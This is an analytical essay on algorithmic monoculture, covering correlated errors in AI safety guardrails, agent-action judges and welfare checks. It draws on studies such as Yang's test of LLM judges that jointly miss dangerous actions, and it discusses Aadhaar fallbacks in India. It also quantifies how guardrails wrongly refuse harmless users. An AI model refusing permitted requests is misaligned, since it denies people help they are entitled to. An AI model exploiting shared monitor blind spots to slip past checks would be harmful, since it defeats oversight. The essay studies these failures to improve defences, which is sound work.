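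A model can pass standard fairness tests, such as equal error rates for men and women, and still reject the same individuals every time. Using models from several companies may not prevent this if the companies all train on the same data. Medical algorithms in the United States, for example, have drawn disproportionately on data from patients in three states.

Creel and Hellman tolerate a single arbitrary decision in fields such as hiring and lending, where employers and lenders mostly set their own criteria. That tolerance does not extend to a farmer who meets the published conditions for a subsidy, because even one wrong refusal denies the farmer something the law promises. A shared guardrail could then repeat the error when the farmer applies for other benefits.

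### Early experiments and a later test

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the argument into a prediction that they call the component-sharing hypothesis. The more that different systems have in common, such as training data or an underlying model, the more often they should all fail the same people. The team measured this with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people every system fails ÷ share expected if failures were unrelated

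If two systems each fail 10 percent of people, by chance alone they would both fail the same person 1 percent of the time. If this actually happens to 3 percent of people, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 3.

The first experiments used records of German loans and a survey of 3.6 million Americans. The team trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same records, and in the other, each learned from different records. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio, although error rates were nearly identical in both versions. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a test that compares only groups could overlook a person whom every model fails.

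Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, systems built on OpenAI's CLIP model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch, contrary to the hypothesis. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the systems from learning oddities of the celebrity photographs. On text, the results mostly fitted the hypothesis, and systems that left the shared model unchanged had the highest ratio.

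These were early experiments with small models, and none involved a real employer or lender. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) comes closer, using data from pymetrics, which sells hiring assessments. Applicants who submitted between two and thirteen applications were considerably more likely to get the same outcome everywhere than the study's baseline predicted. Some may have deserved the same result each time, so the excess may not all be shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests newer models on real résumés and finds that they tend to agree even when they are wrong.

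### The defence of a single algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics miscount the people a shared algorithm shuts out. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem that helped start the debate. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will end up without one, whether the firms share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. Someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another with the same ranking, because once the top candidate has taken a job, the next firm hires the runner-up.

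Separate algorithms do change who loses out, but they don't necessarily protect minorities. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 are, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that with 90 algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, a group's risk of complete exclusion is the same either way. If every available algorithm puts some group last, sharing one is worse. If none does, separate algorithms are worse, because an unlucky combination of their rankings can still exclude a whole group.

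Nor do separate algorithms guarantee that people take turns at losing. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and their rankings are exact opposites:

| | First firm's ranking | Second firm's ranking | Without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | Asha, Bina, Chitra | Chitra, Bina, Asha | Bina |
| Next year, both reversed | Chitra, Bina, Asha | Asha, Bina, Chitra | Bina |

Bina loses twice, although both firms have completely changed their minds. With one shared ranking, the reversal would have given Chitra's loss to Asha.

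Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires using separate algorithms to give more people a chance, because some candidates have a stronger claim to the job than others. They also think bias is easier to find and remove with a single algorithm, because outcomes follow directly from one ranking instead of depending on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire.

They take the loss of information more seriously. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms picked better people when each made its own estimate than when they all shared one based on a single opinion. Sharing an average of all the firms' opinions worked slightly better than separate estimates, so a shared system can avoid the weakness by not relying on one opinion. They concede that collecting all those opinions may be impractical.

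### Thresholds and fixed places

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of jobs. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a person would be more likely to find work if firms used several algorithms than if they all used one. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean that using more algorithms created more jobs. They also accept that a single ranking would probably exclude more people where places are unlimited, as with film awards, since every ceremony could name the same best actor. Award shows have a reason to differ because they compete for viewers, but ministries don't compete for an audience. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, which also work differently from hiring, to future research.

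Guardrails and welfare checks are threshold cases. A guardrail blocks whatever scores above a set level, and there is no quota of answers. When it wrongly refuses one grower, no other grower gets an answer instead. Likewise, when a fingerprint check turns a family away from a ration shop, no other family becomes entitled to its grain.

Suppose 100 growers apply for 90 places on training courses at three colleges. Ten miss out however the colleges choose. Now suppose the 100 growers want advice from three phone lines, and each line's guardrail wrongly refuses ten of them. If the lines share a guardrail, the same ten growers get no answer anywhere. If the lines use three guardrails whose errors are unrelated, each grower has only a one in 1,000 chance of being refused by all three, so probably everyone gets an answer. The main defence of monoculture in hiring, that the same number of people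 miss out whether or not employers share an algorithm, therefore fails for guardrails.

The point about finding bias does carry over, since an auditor has only one guardrail to test. So does the objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan think is perhaps the most compelling. A system that always does what has looked best so far can stop learning. They simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options with unknown average payoffs. If the better option gave poor results by chance early on, people who shared all their experience could abandon it for good. When separate groups learned only from their own members, the population identified the better option more often.

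Hiring forces some exploration because firms must work down the list to fill their jobs. Even so, separate algorithms did better in the simulations. A guardrail, unlike a hiring firm, can reject every doubtful case. If two accidents led a shared guardrail to block all questions about mixing pesticides, no line would gather evidence that most of those questions were safe to answer. The operator could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of blocked questions to an agronomist. Large online platforms already run similar experiments by sometimes showing results they expect to be slightly worse.

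### Random and persistent errors

The harm a shared guardrail does also depends on whether its errors repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless requests, and a million people make three requests each.

If the errors are random, the chance of being wrongly refused three times in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so one person in a population of a million gets no help. If the errors always affect the same people, 1 percent of the population, or 10,000 people, get no help. The guardrail makes 30,000 wrong refusals in both cases, so the operator's dashboard would show the same 1 percent error rate. On Bommasani and colleagues' measure, the random errors would score 1 and the persistent ones 10,000.

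If a tenth of the wrong refusals always hit the same people and the rest were random, about 1,000 people would still be wrongly refused all three times, most of them because of that tenth.

Guardrails probably tend to repeat the same errors, because a classifier normally gives the same sentence the same score each time. A grower can rephrase a request but can't easily change an accent or a first language.

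When only one department pays a benefit, people whose valid claims fail can't get it elsewhere, even if each department has its own guardrail. But separate guardrails do spread the errors across people differently than a shared one would. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a million people each claim three benefits, and 1 percent of valid claims fail for each benefit.

| People affected | Three guardrails with unrelated errors | One guardrail with persistent errors |
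|---|---|---|
| Lose one benefit | 29,403 | 0 |
| Lose two benefits | 297 | 0 |
| Lose all three | 1 | 10,000 |

Both arrangements wrongly deny 30,000 claims. The shared guardrail harms about a third as many people, but each of them loses all three benefits. That is worse if losing three benefits does more than three times the harm of losing one. For a poor household it probably does, since a family that loses its gas subsidy can get by more easily if it still has its grain. On the other hand, an operator that looked for the 10,000 people harmed by the shared guardrail would have one fault to find and repair instead of three.

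### Errors by language

Language is one likely source of persistent errors, because people use the same one in every call. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a guard model on English and ten Indian languages and compared it with CultureGuard, a multilingual model from 2025. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for judging whether a user's request is safe:

| Language | IndicGuard | CultureGuard |
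|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 86.0 |
| Hindi | 88.7 | 83.1 |
| Gujarati | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Marathi | 88.6 | 82.8 |
| Telugu | 88.1 | 81.3 |
| Punjabi | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| Kannada | 88.0 | 81.6 |
| Bengali | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| Urdu | 87.4 | 80.2 |
| Malayalam | 87.4 | 78.9 |
| Tamil | 87.2 | 81.8 |

Both models perform best in English. The gap between English and the weakest language is about 7 points for CultureGuard and less than 2 for IndicGuard, so training on Indian languages seems to have removed most of the gap.

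The gap returns for languages missing from IndicGuard's training data. It scored 83.9 in Nepali, 82.9 in Assamese, 80.6 in Maithili, 79.1 in Sanskrit, 76.9 in Dogri and 75.3 in Konkani, the main language of Goa. It misjudged about a quarter of the Konkani requests. A national guardrail that covered only the largest languages could therefore work about equally well for most callers but much worse for the same minorities on every phone line that used it.

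These scores probably make the languages look more alike than they would on real calls. Bramhecha and colleagues built most of the test by running English and Hindi text through Google Translate, so it compares translations of largely the same requests. Translated text is unlikely to contain the slang, mixed languages and speech-recognition errors of a real phone call. The team acknowledges that dialects are underrepresented and that the model may miss new slang. Reza and colleagues' Bengali farm questions suggest how much wording can matter within one language. Local training doesn't always close the gap between languages. Singapore's LionGuard 2 did worse in Tamil than in the country's other languages on one local benchmark.

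### What a test score leaves out

High accuracy on a test set shows that a guardrail usually agrees with the test's labels. Like an F1 score, it doesn't show how many harmless requests the guardrail will refuse in use. Suppose two guardrails face a test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests:

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 220 | 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 | 220 |
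| Accuracy | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| Harmless requests refused per million in use | About 20,000 | About 220,000 |

The last row assumes that one request in a thousand is harmful and that error rates in use match those in the test. The two guardrails have the same accuracy, but B would refuse eleven times as many innocent callers.

In 2024, while building the first LionGuard, GovTech Singapore tested several language models on 200 difficult Singlish texts, 143 unsafe and 57 safe. Meta's Llama 2 caught every unsafe text, and 73 percent of the texts it flagged were unsafe, which gives it a respectable F1 score of about 84 percent. But those figures also mean that it flagged about 53 of the 57 safe texts. The developers noticed this and dropped the model.

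Bramhecha and colleagues don't give false-refusal rates by language. They report that IndicGuard refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest, which mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with questions that are dangerous. However, their accuracy figures of 100 percent on safe prompts, 58.57 percent on unsafe ones and 58.67 percent overall are possible only if about one prompt in 400 counted as safe. The result therefore seems to rest on one or two prompts, perhaps because of a labelling error, and is no evidence that the model rarely refuses harmless questions.

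The labels can also be debatable. One Marathi example in the IndicGuard data, a request for help with an essay in favour of British rule in India, is labelled "unsafe", but a history teacher might set that essay. A guardrail that refused all such requests would score higher on the test than one that helped the pupil.

To find persistent errors, an operator would need several real requests from each of many people, and human reviewers to judge which were harmless. Suppose it sampled 10,000 callers who had each asked three harmless questions, and the guardrail had refused 3 percent of the questions. If refusals were random, probably nobody would have been refused all three times. If 60 people had been, the operator could look for what they had in common. It should check individuals before languages, since Bommasani and colleagues' results suggest that group averages can hide people who get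 the wrong result every time.

### Equally accurate models that err differently

A country can share data and standards without every guardrail making the same mistakes. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes model multiplicity, in which models are equally accurate at a task but work differently inside. When they also give different answers to the same cases, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Two classifiers might each misjudge a different five calls out of 100. A grower refused by one could then get an answer from the other, with no loss of overall accuracy.

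Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how to deliberately produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The surest method is to train each model on its own independent sample of data. If each model has a chance *q* of failing a person, the chance that *t* such models all fail that person is *q* to the power *t*. With a *q* of 1 percent and three models, that is one in a million, as with the random errors above.

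Independent samples are expensive, so Cohen and colleagues also ask what one dataset can do. The answer depends on why a model fails. Training usually involves some random choices, and if a failure comes from an unlucky choice, training again on the same data may fix it. They prove this for learners whose predictions, once the random choices are fixed, hardly change from one sample to another:

chance that all *k* models fail a person ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)<sup>*k*</sup>

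Here ρ is the largest chance that a prediction changes between samples. If *q* is 1 percent and ρ is 0.0001, the limit for three models is 27 in a million, and it holds for at least 99 percent of possible datasets. But such stable learners need far more data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues consider separate samples more practical unless someone needs the stability for another reason.

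Retraining a guardrail on the same data can't help people whose words are missing from it. Suppose a dialect phrase for pesticide occurs in one call in 10,000. A random training set of 10,000 calls has a 37 percent chance of missing the phrase, and then every model trained on that set may refuse everyone who uses the phrase. With 50,000 calls, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. For speakers of small languages, collecting more calls probably matters more than training more models.

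Cohen and colleagues suggest that when the amount of data is fixed, fewer people will often be failed twice if two weaker models are trained on separate halves than if one model is trained on everything and used twice. A public body could apply this by publishing several guardrails trained on different parts of a national collection. But the results are mathematical, and nobody has tested them on guardrails. Splitting the data could also leave too little to train on for a language with only a few thousand examples.

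Using different guardrails on different lines would also help attackers, who need to get through on only one. In the table's hypothetical case, each caller tries all three lines. Each model always refuses the same 1 percent of harmless callers and always misses the same 20 percent of harmful ones, and the three models' errors are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Harmless callers refused everywhere | Harmful callers answered at least once |
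|---|---|---|
| Every line uses the same model | 1 percent | 20 percent |
| Each line uses a different model | 0.0001 percent | 48.8 percent |
| Every line uses a majority vote of all three | 0.03 percent | 10.4 percent |

Using different models suits questions about crop prices and weather, where a missed harm does little damage. For poisons and overdoses, the majority vote looks better because it makes fewer errors of both kinds than one shared model. It is also a form of Hedden and Raghavan's improved monoculture, with one shared decision based on several models' outputs. The operator would have to run three models for every request, and the gain would shrink if the models made the same mistakes.

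## Would separate guardrails fail independently?

The more often the three models miss the same cases, the smaller the majority vote's gain would be. If a second guardrail misses exactly the same cases as the first, the country pays for it but gets no extra protection. Engineers have tested for this overlap since the 1980s, first in programs written by people and more recently in AI models. In October 2026, one researcher tested for it in checks that closely resemble guardrails.

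### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a farm line runs two checks on every request, and a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. The chance of that is:

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful requests that each check misses on its own. Their product is the joint miss rate if the checks fail independently, and the second term adds the extra joint misses that come from correlation. The correlation between the two checks' misses, ρ (rho), is 0 when a miss by one check doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and 1 when both miss exactly the same requests. The square root scales the correlation to the error rates, so the second term is small when either check rarely misses.

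If two checks each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and fail independently, 1 percent of harmful requests will get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their failures raises that to 5.5 percent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

The formula also works for false refusals. The last two columns of this table are based on the assumption that each check wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless requests.

| Correlation | Harmful requests both miss | Harmless requests at least one blocks | Harmless requests both block |
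|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 percent | 3.96 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 0.25 | 3.25 percent | 3.47 percent | 0.53 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 percent | 2.98 percent | 1.02 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |

A second independent check nearly doubles the share of good requests blocked, to about 4 percent. If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 3 percent, so a second check that overlaps with the first is less useful but also blocks fewer additional good requests.

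Of every million growers who try two lines with separate guardrails, both lines refuse about 400 if the guardrails are independent and about 10,200 if their correlation is 0.5 (last column).

### Programs that failed together

The doubt about independence comes from software for critical systems. Some engineers proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and deciding the output by vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed.

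Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

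Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle could be 0 or 180 degrees. Using programs from two universities did not prevent this. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

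Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. They had tested one small program, and their original conclusion accepted that voting might still help, though by less than the theory predicted.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Twenty-three models each wrote the missile program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a further million tests, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

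Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

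*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have produced, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 95 percent. When all five programs came from one model, voting produced less than 30 percent of the gain expected from independent failures.

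Common standards could also lead separate guardrails to fail in the same way. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification that every model received. If a national standard defined "dangerous pesticide advice" ambiguously, operators who built their guardrails separately could still misread the definition in the same way.

### The same wrong answers

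AI models also often give the same wrong answers to questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In a second comparison, using a leaderboard of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Unrelated people would probably also agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

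Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when their companies and architectures differed. If guardrails follow this pattern, replacing two mediocre products with two good ones would reduce the number of mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be common to both products.

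Models also make similar errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation comes from the questions themselves, because an unexpected event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models tested are also old now.

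*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with one true and one false answer. The error correlation was 0.68 between separate runs of the same small model and 0.40 between models from different families. If two guardrails each missed 10 percent of harmful requests and had these correlations, both would miss 7.1 percent of harmful requests when using the same model and 4.6 percent when using models from different families. Using different families would therefore help, but the joint rate would still be far above the 1 percent expected if the guardrails failed independently.

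Adding more models has diminishing returns. Begin and colleagues estimate how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.5. These figures come from a formula for the value of combining forecasts, so they don't directly give the chance that every guardrail misses the same request.

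One likely cause is preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or an automated judge preferred. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between runs of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This shows that the training makes one model more consistent in its errors, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike.

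### When a vote does worse than one model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

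The team concludes that consensus can't make up for weak models. That is right if someone already knows which model is best. But the average model scored only about 75 percent, and the vote beat that by roughly ten percentage points, so a small clinic that can't compare products might reasonably prefer the vote. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote of 15 such models would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

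Some of the overlap in the models' errors came from the test. A few questions required a document the models did not have, and others depended on rulings too recent to be in their training data. One answer option, "thirty percent (10%)", contradicted itself. Guardrails could share errors for similar reasons, for example if the government banned a pesticide last week and none of them had the new list.

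Choosing models from different companies is a poor way to avoid shared errors. In the Colombian test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also makes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to compare how the models put text together. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share a lot of structure.

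Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten sets of questions with definite answers. Models whose writing differed more in structure tended to share fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the answers' meaning. Models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers after controlling for differences in structure.

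The relationship is weak but has some practical value. Groups of five chosen for differences in structure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou suspect that larger gains are hard to find because companies use similar training data and methods and may train their models on one another's output. Their method would need adapting for guardrails that return only a score, since a score gives the compressor almost nothing to compare.

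### From exam questions to safety checks

These studies show that models share errors, but we can't infer from most of them how often two guardrails would miss the same request. Two models can choose different wrong answers to an exam question, but a guardrail can only block or allow a request, so two guardrails that are both wrong have made the same mistake. The 60 and 87 percent figures therefore have no direct counterpart in safety filtering, where the important number is how often both guardrails are wrong.

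In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured that number for checks on AI agents' actions. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, such as a command to delete a database, 560 of which should have been blocked. Yang ran the actions past a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. They both missed the same 5.2 percent of actions, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4 percent. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected under independence.

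Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent checks:

equivalent checks = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one check)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the individual rates. The answer is about 1.3 for the two Anthropic judges and ranged from 1.2 to 1.6 across all the pairs of judges. For a judge combined with the rules, it was 1.8 to 2.1. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference. A later test with a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek also found about as much overlap between companies as within one.

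For the farm line, this favours combining a language model with a check that works differently, such as comparing a dose with an official table. Such checks help less with questions that no simple rule can settle, such as whether an answer is political. The dose check is also not independent if the model drafted its answer from the same faulty table.

The rules also had serious weaknesses. Their developers tuned them on one part of the test and patched them using another. On a third part, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 53 percent of dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky code, the failures of paired rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

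Yang also shows that a check can look better than it is when its referrals to a human count as catches. OpenAI's judge missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions when referrals counted, but 9.8 percent when they did not. An operator with nobody to review referrals at night should use the second figure.

The test did not include attacks adapted to the checks, so the overlap could be greater against a determined attacker. The cause of the overlap is also uncertain. Depending on the method, Yang attributes between 32 and 62 percent of the judges' excess joint misses to some actions being harder to assess. Changing suppliers will do little if difficulty is the main cause, but a supplier with different data might help if the main cause is shared training.

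These correlations cover only harms that guardrails missed, so they don't show whether guardrails wrongly refuse the same people. If a request had to pass both a strict guardrail and a lax one, such as Gemma 3 and LlamaGuard 3 in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), most refusals would come from the stricter one.

### Hidden shared suppliers

Operators that get guardrails from different suppliers can still depend on the same model, labelling system or data centre without knowing it. Suppose Maharashtra's farm line buys a guardrail from a start-up, the dairy cooperative downloads a free one, and a bank hires a large vendor. The start-up may have adapted the same free model that the cooperative uses. The large vendor may have trained its model on examples labelled by the same AI system that labelled the start-up's data. All three guardrails may run in the same cloud data centre.

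Sometimes two models' names show that they share a base model. The Colombian vote counted Meta's Llama 3.3 and Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron as two of its 15 models. In other cases, the only evidence is in the models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. The match suggests a shared component but doesn't prove one.

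The farm assistant and its guardrail can also share a model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model asked to check software will tend to overlook the weaknesses it would have introduced. By the same reasoning, a guardrail built from the assistant's model might accept the assistant's mistakes about doses. This is an argument by analogy, and an operator would have to test it.

Even when an operator requests a specific model, the service may use a different one. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recorded with each call. Requests for "deepseek-chat" all went to a model called deepseek-v4-flash. Two operators could therefore name different models in their contracts and end up using the same one.

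Versions can also behave very differently. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms, though some of the difference may come from how Yang ran the two tests. An unannounced version change could make a balanced pair of guardrails refuse far more farmers.

A shared cloud or gateway mainly causes shared outages. Manrique and colleagues reached all 15 models through one gateway, OpenRouter, so a failure there could have cut off every one. If two guardrails are each down for 0.5 percent of the year and their outages are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a shared cloud provider, the overlap is about 22 hours.

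Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use. A similar rule for guardrail operators would need to cover the base model, the source of the training labels, the hosting provider and the version that handled each request. Some suppliers won't know all of this about their own suppliers.

A regulator could also measure the overlap directly by sending the same test requests to both guardrails. If each missed 10 percent of 560 harmful requests, independent guardrails would both miss about 6 of them, while guardrails with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 31. The regulator could detect a difference that large without any information about suppliers. A similar test with harmless requests would measure shared false refusals.

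Testing can't establish that joint failures are extremely rare, though. Butler and Finelli made this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Two guardrails that never missed the same request in a test of 560 could still have a true joint miss rate of about 0.5 percent. A regulator would need about 3 million harmful test requests without a joint miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in a million.

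## Can fallbacks and appeals repair a shared layer?

Testing can't rule out every failure, so defenders of shared layers also promise exceptions for people whose checks fail, appeals for people wrongly refused, and monitoring to find those who never appeal. India has made such promises about Aadhaar for years, with mixed results.

### Exceptions at the counter

Since late 2017 India's central government has told offices that when a fingerprint fails, they should first scan the person's iris or face, then send a one-time code to the person's phone, and finally accept a paper Aadhaar letter with a QR code that an official can verify. In 2018 the Supreme Court also recognised that compulsory checks could exclude people and that fallbacks would be important, according to *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022).

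Each step requires something that the person may not have. One-time codes did little for ration customers in Jharkhand because few had constant access to a phone whose number was correctly linked to Aadhaar. In October 2026 officials in Kushinagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, told ration dealers to send codes to older people whose fingerprints or eye scans fail. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) presents this as a new arrangement, almost nine years after the national instruction. One sub-district there has 184 shops and about 85,500 ration cards, but there are no figures on how many customers have used a code. Gajbhiye reports in *Latur* that officials in Latur, Maharashtra, set up a special procedure for elderly farmers with unreadable fingerprints to claim under a 2026 loan waiver.

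A fallback can also shut out a different group. In 2018 the UIDAI promoted face checks as a way to reduce exclusion (Kotwal and Ramaswami, 2018, *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude*). On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court threatened the UIDAI and the central government with contempt proceedings unless they set out a timetable for changing those checks so that blind and low-vision people could use them without help. The lawyer who brought the case said earlier court directions had produced no workable solution (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*).

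Andhra Pradesh has the best record. Its smartcard programme let officials take fingerprints on paper or vouch for people, and Muralidharan and colleagues found no evidence that it excluded anyone. A later survey in the state's Krishna district covered Aadhaar checks, which village revenue officers could override. About 2 percent of people reported losing rations to a technical failure, and the researchers found that officials resolved these cases quickly. Krishna is the state's richest district, so poorer places may do worse. In Rajasthan, 70 percent of those who lost rations to a failed check had to come back the next day.

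Better exceptions would still leave much of the exclusion in place. In a 2019 national survey, Aadhaar problems kept 1.5 percent of people from their rations, while other problems kept 3.2 percent from theirs. For the rural jobs programme, the figures were 1 percent and 31 percent.

### The October 2026 notification

On 14 October 2026 the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued a notification. Two Hindi newspapers, Patrika and Amar Ujala, reported it as a general relief that let people get government benefits without Aadhaar and required officials to consider other documents when a machine failed.

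The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) describes what is probably the same ministry order, but with a much narrower scope. In this account, the order covers school scholarships for children who lost their parents to Covid-19, and it requires Aadhaar, then lists exceptions. The narrower account is more likely to be right, because a week later Patrika's *Aadhaar Authentication Rules* (2026) reported similar provisions for another scholarship, and these would have been unnecessary if a general rule already existed.

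Under the order, no child loses the scholarship because a check fails or because the child has no Aadhaar number. A child without a number can show proof of age and a receipt for an Aadhaar application, so even this alternative requires applying for Aadhaar. Scholarship holders over 18 can use a voter card, driving licence, passport or ration card. The ration card is a weak alternative because states have deleted many cards that weren't linked to Aadhaar. The order also allows one-time codes "wherever feasible", which leaves the office to decide what is feasible.

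### Replacing Aadhaar with voter ID

On 30 October 2026 Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister for village councils, proposed a different repair. He complained that local centres could make an Aadhaar card for anyone within five minutes. Under a new village development scheme, he said, people would instead identify themselves with a biometric check and their voter ID number, as Choubey (2026) reports in *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*. After protests, he said on 6 November that the voter number would be used in addition to Aadhaar, according to IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words* (2026). By 16 November no government order had been reported, and it was still unclear which benefits he meant.

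The main objection to this proposal is that it relies on another list with the same weakness. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) reports that a revision of the electoral rolls has removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people. Some of those people had presumably died or moved, but anyone removed by mistake could lose a pension along with a vote. Children and non-citizens also cannot get voter cards, and the proposal would keep the biometric check that already fails people.

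Requiring a second document has the opposite effect from accepting one as an alternative. Suppose 4 percent of eligible people fail the Aadhaar check and 5 percent are missing from the voter roll:

| Share of eligible people excluded | If the two problems are unrelated | If their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| They must pass both checks | 8.8 percent | 6.7 percent |
| They may use either | 0.2 percent | 2.3 percent |

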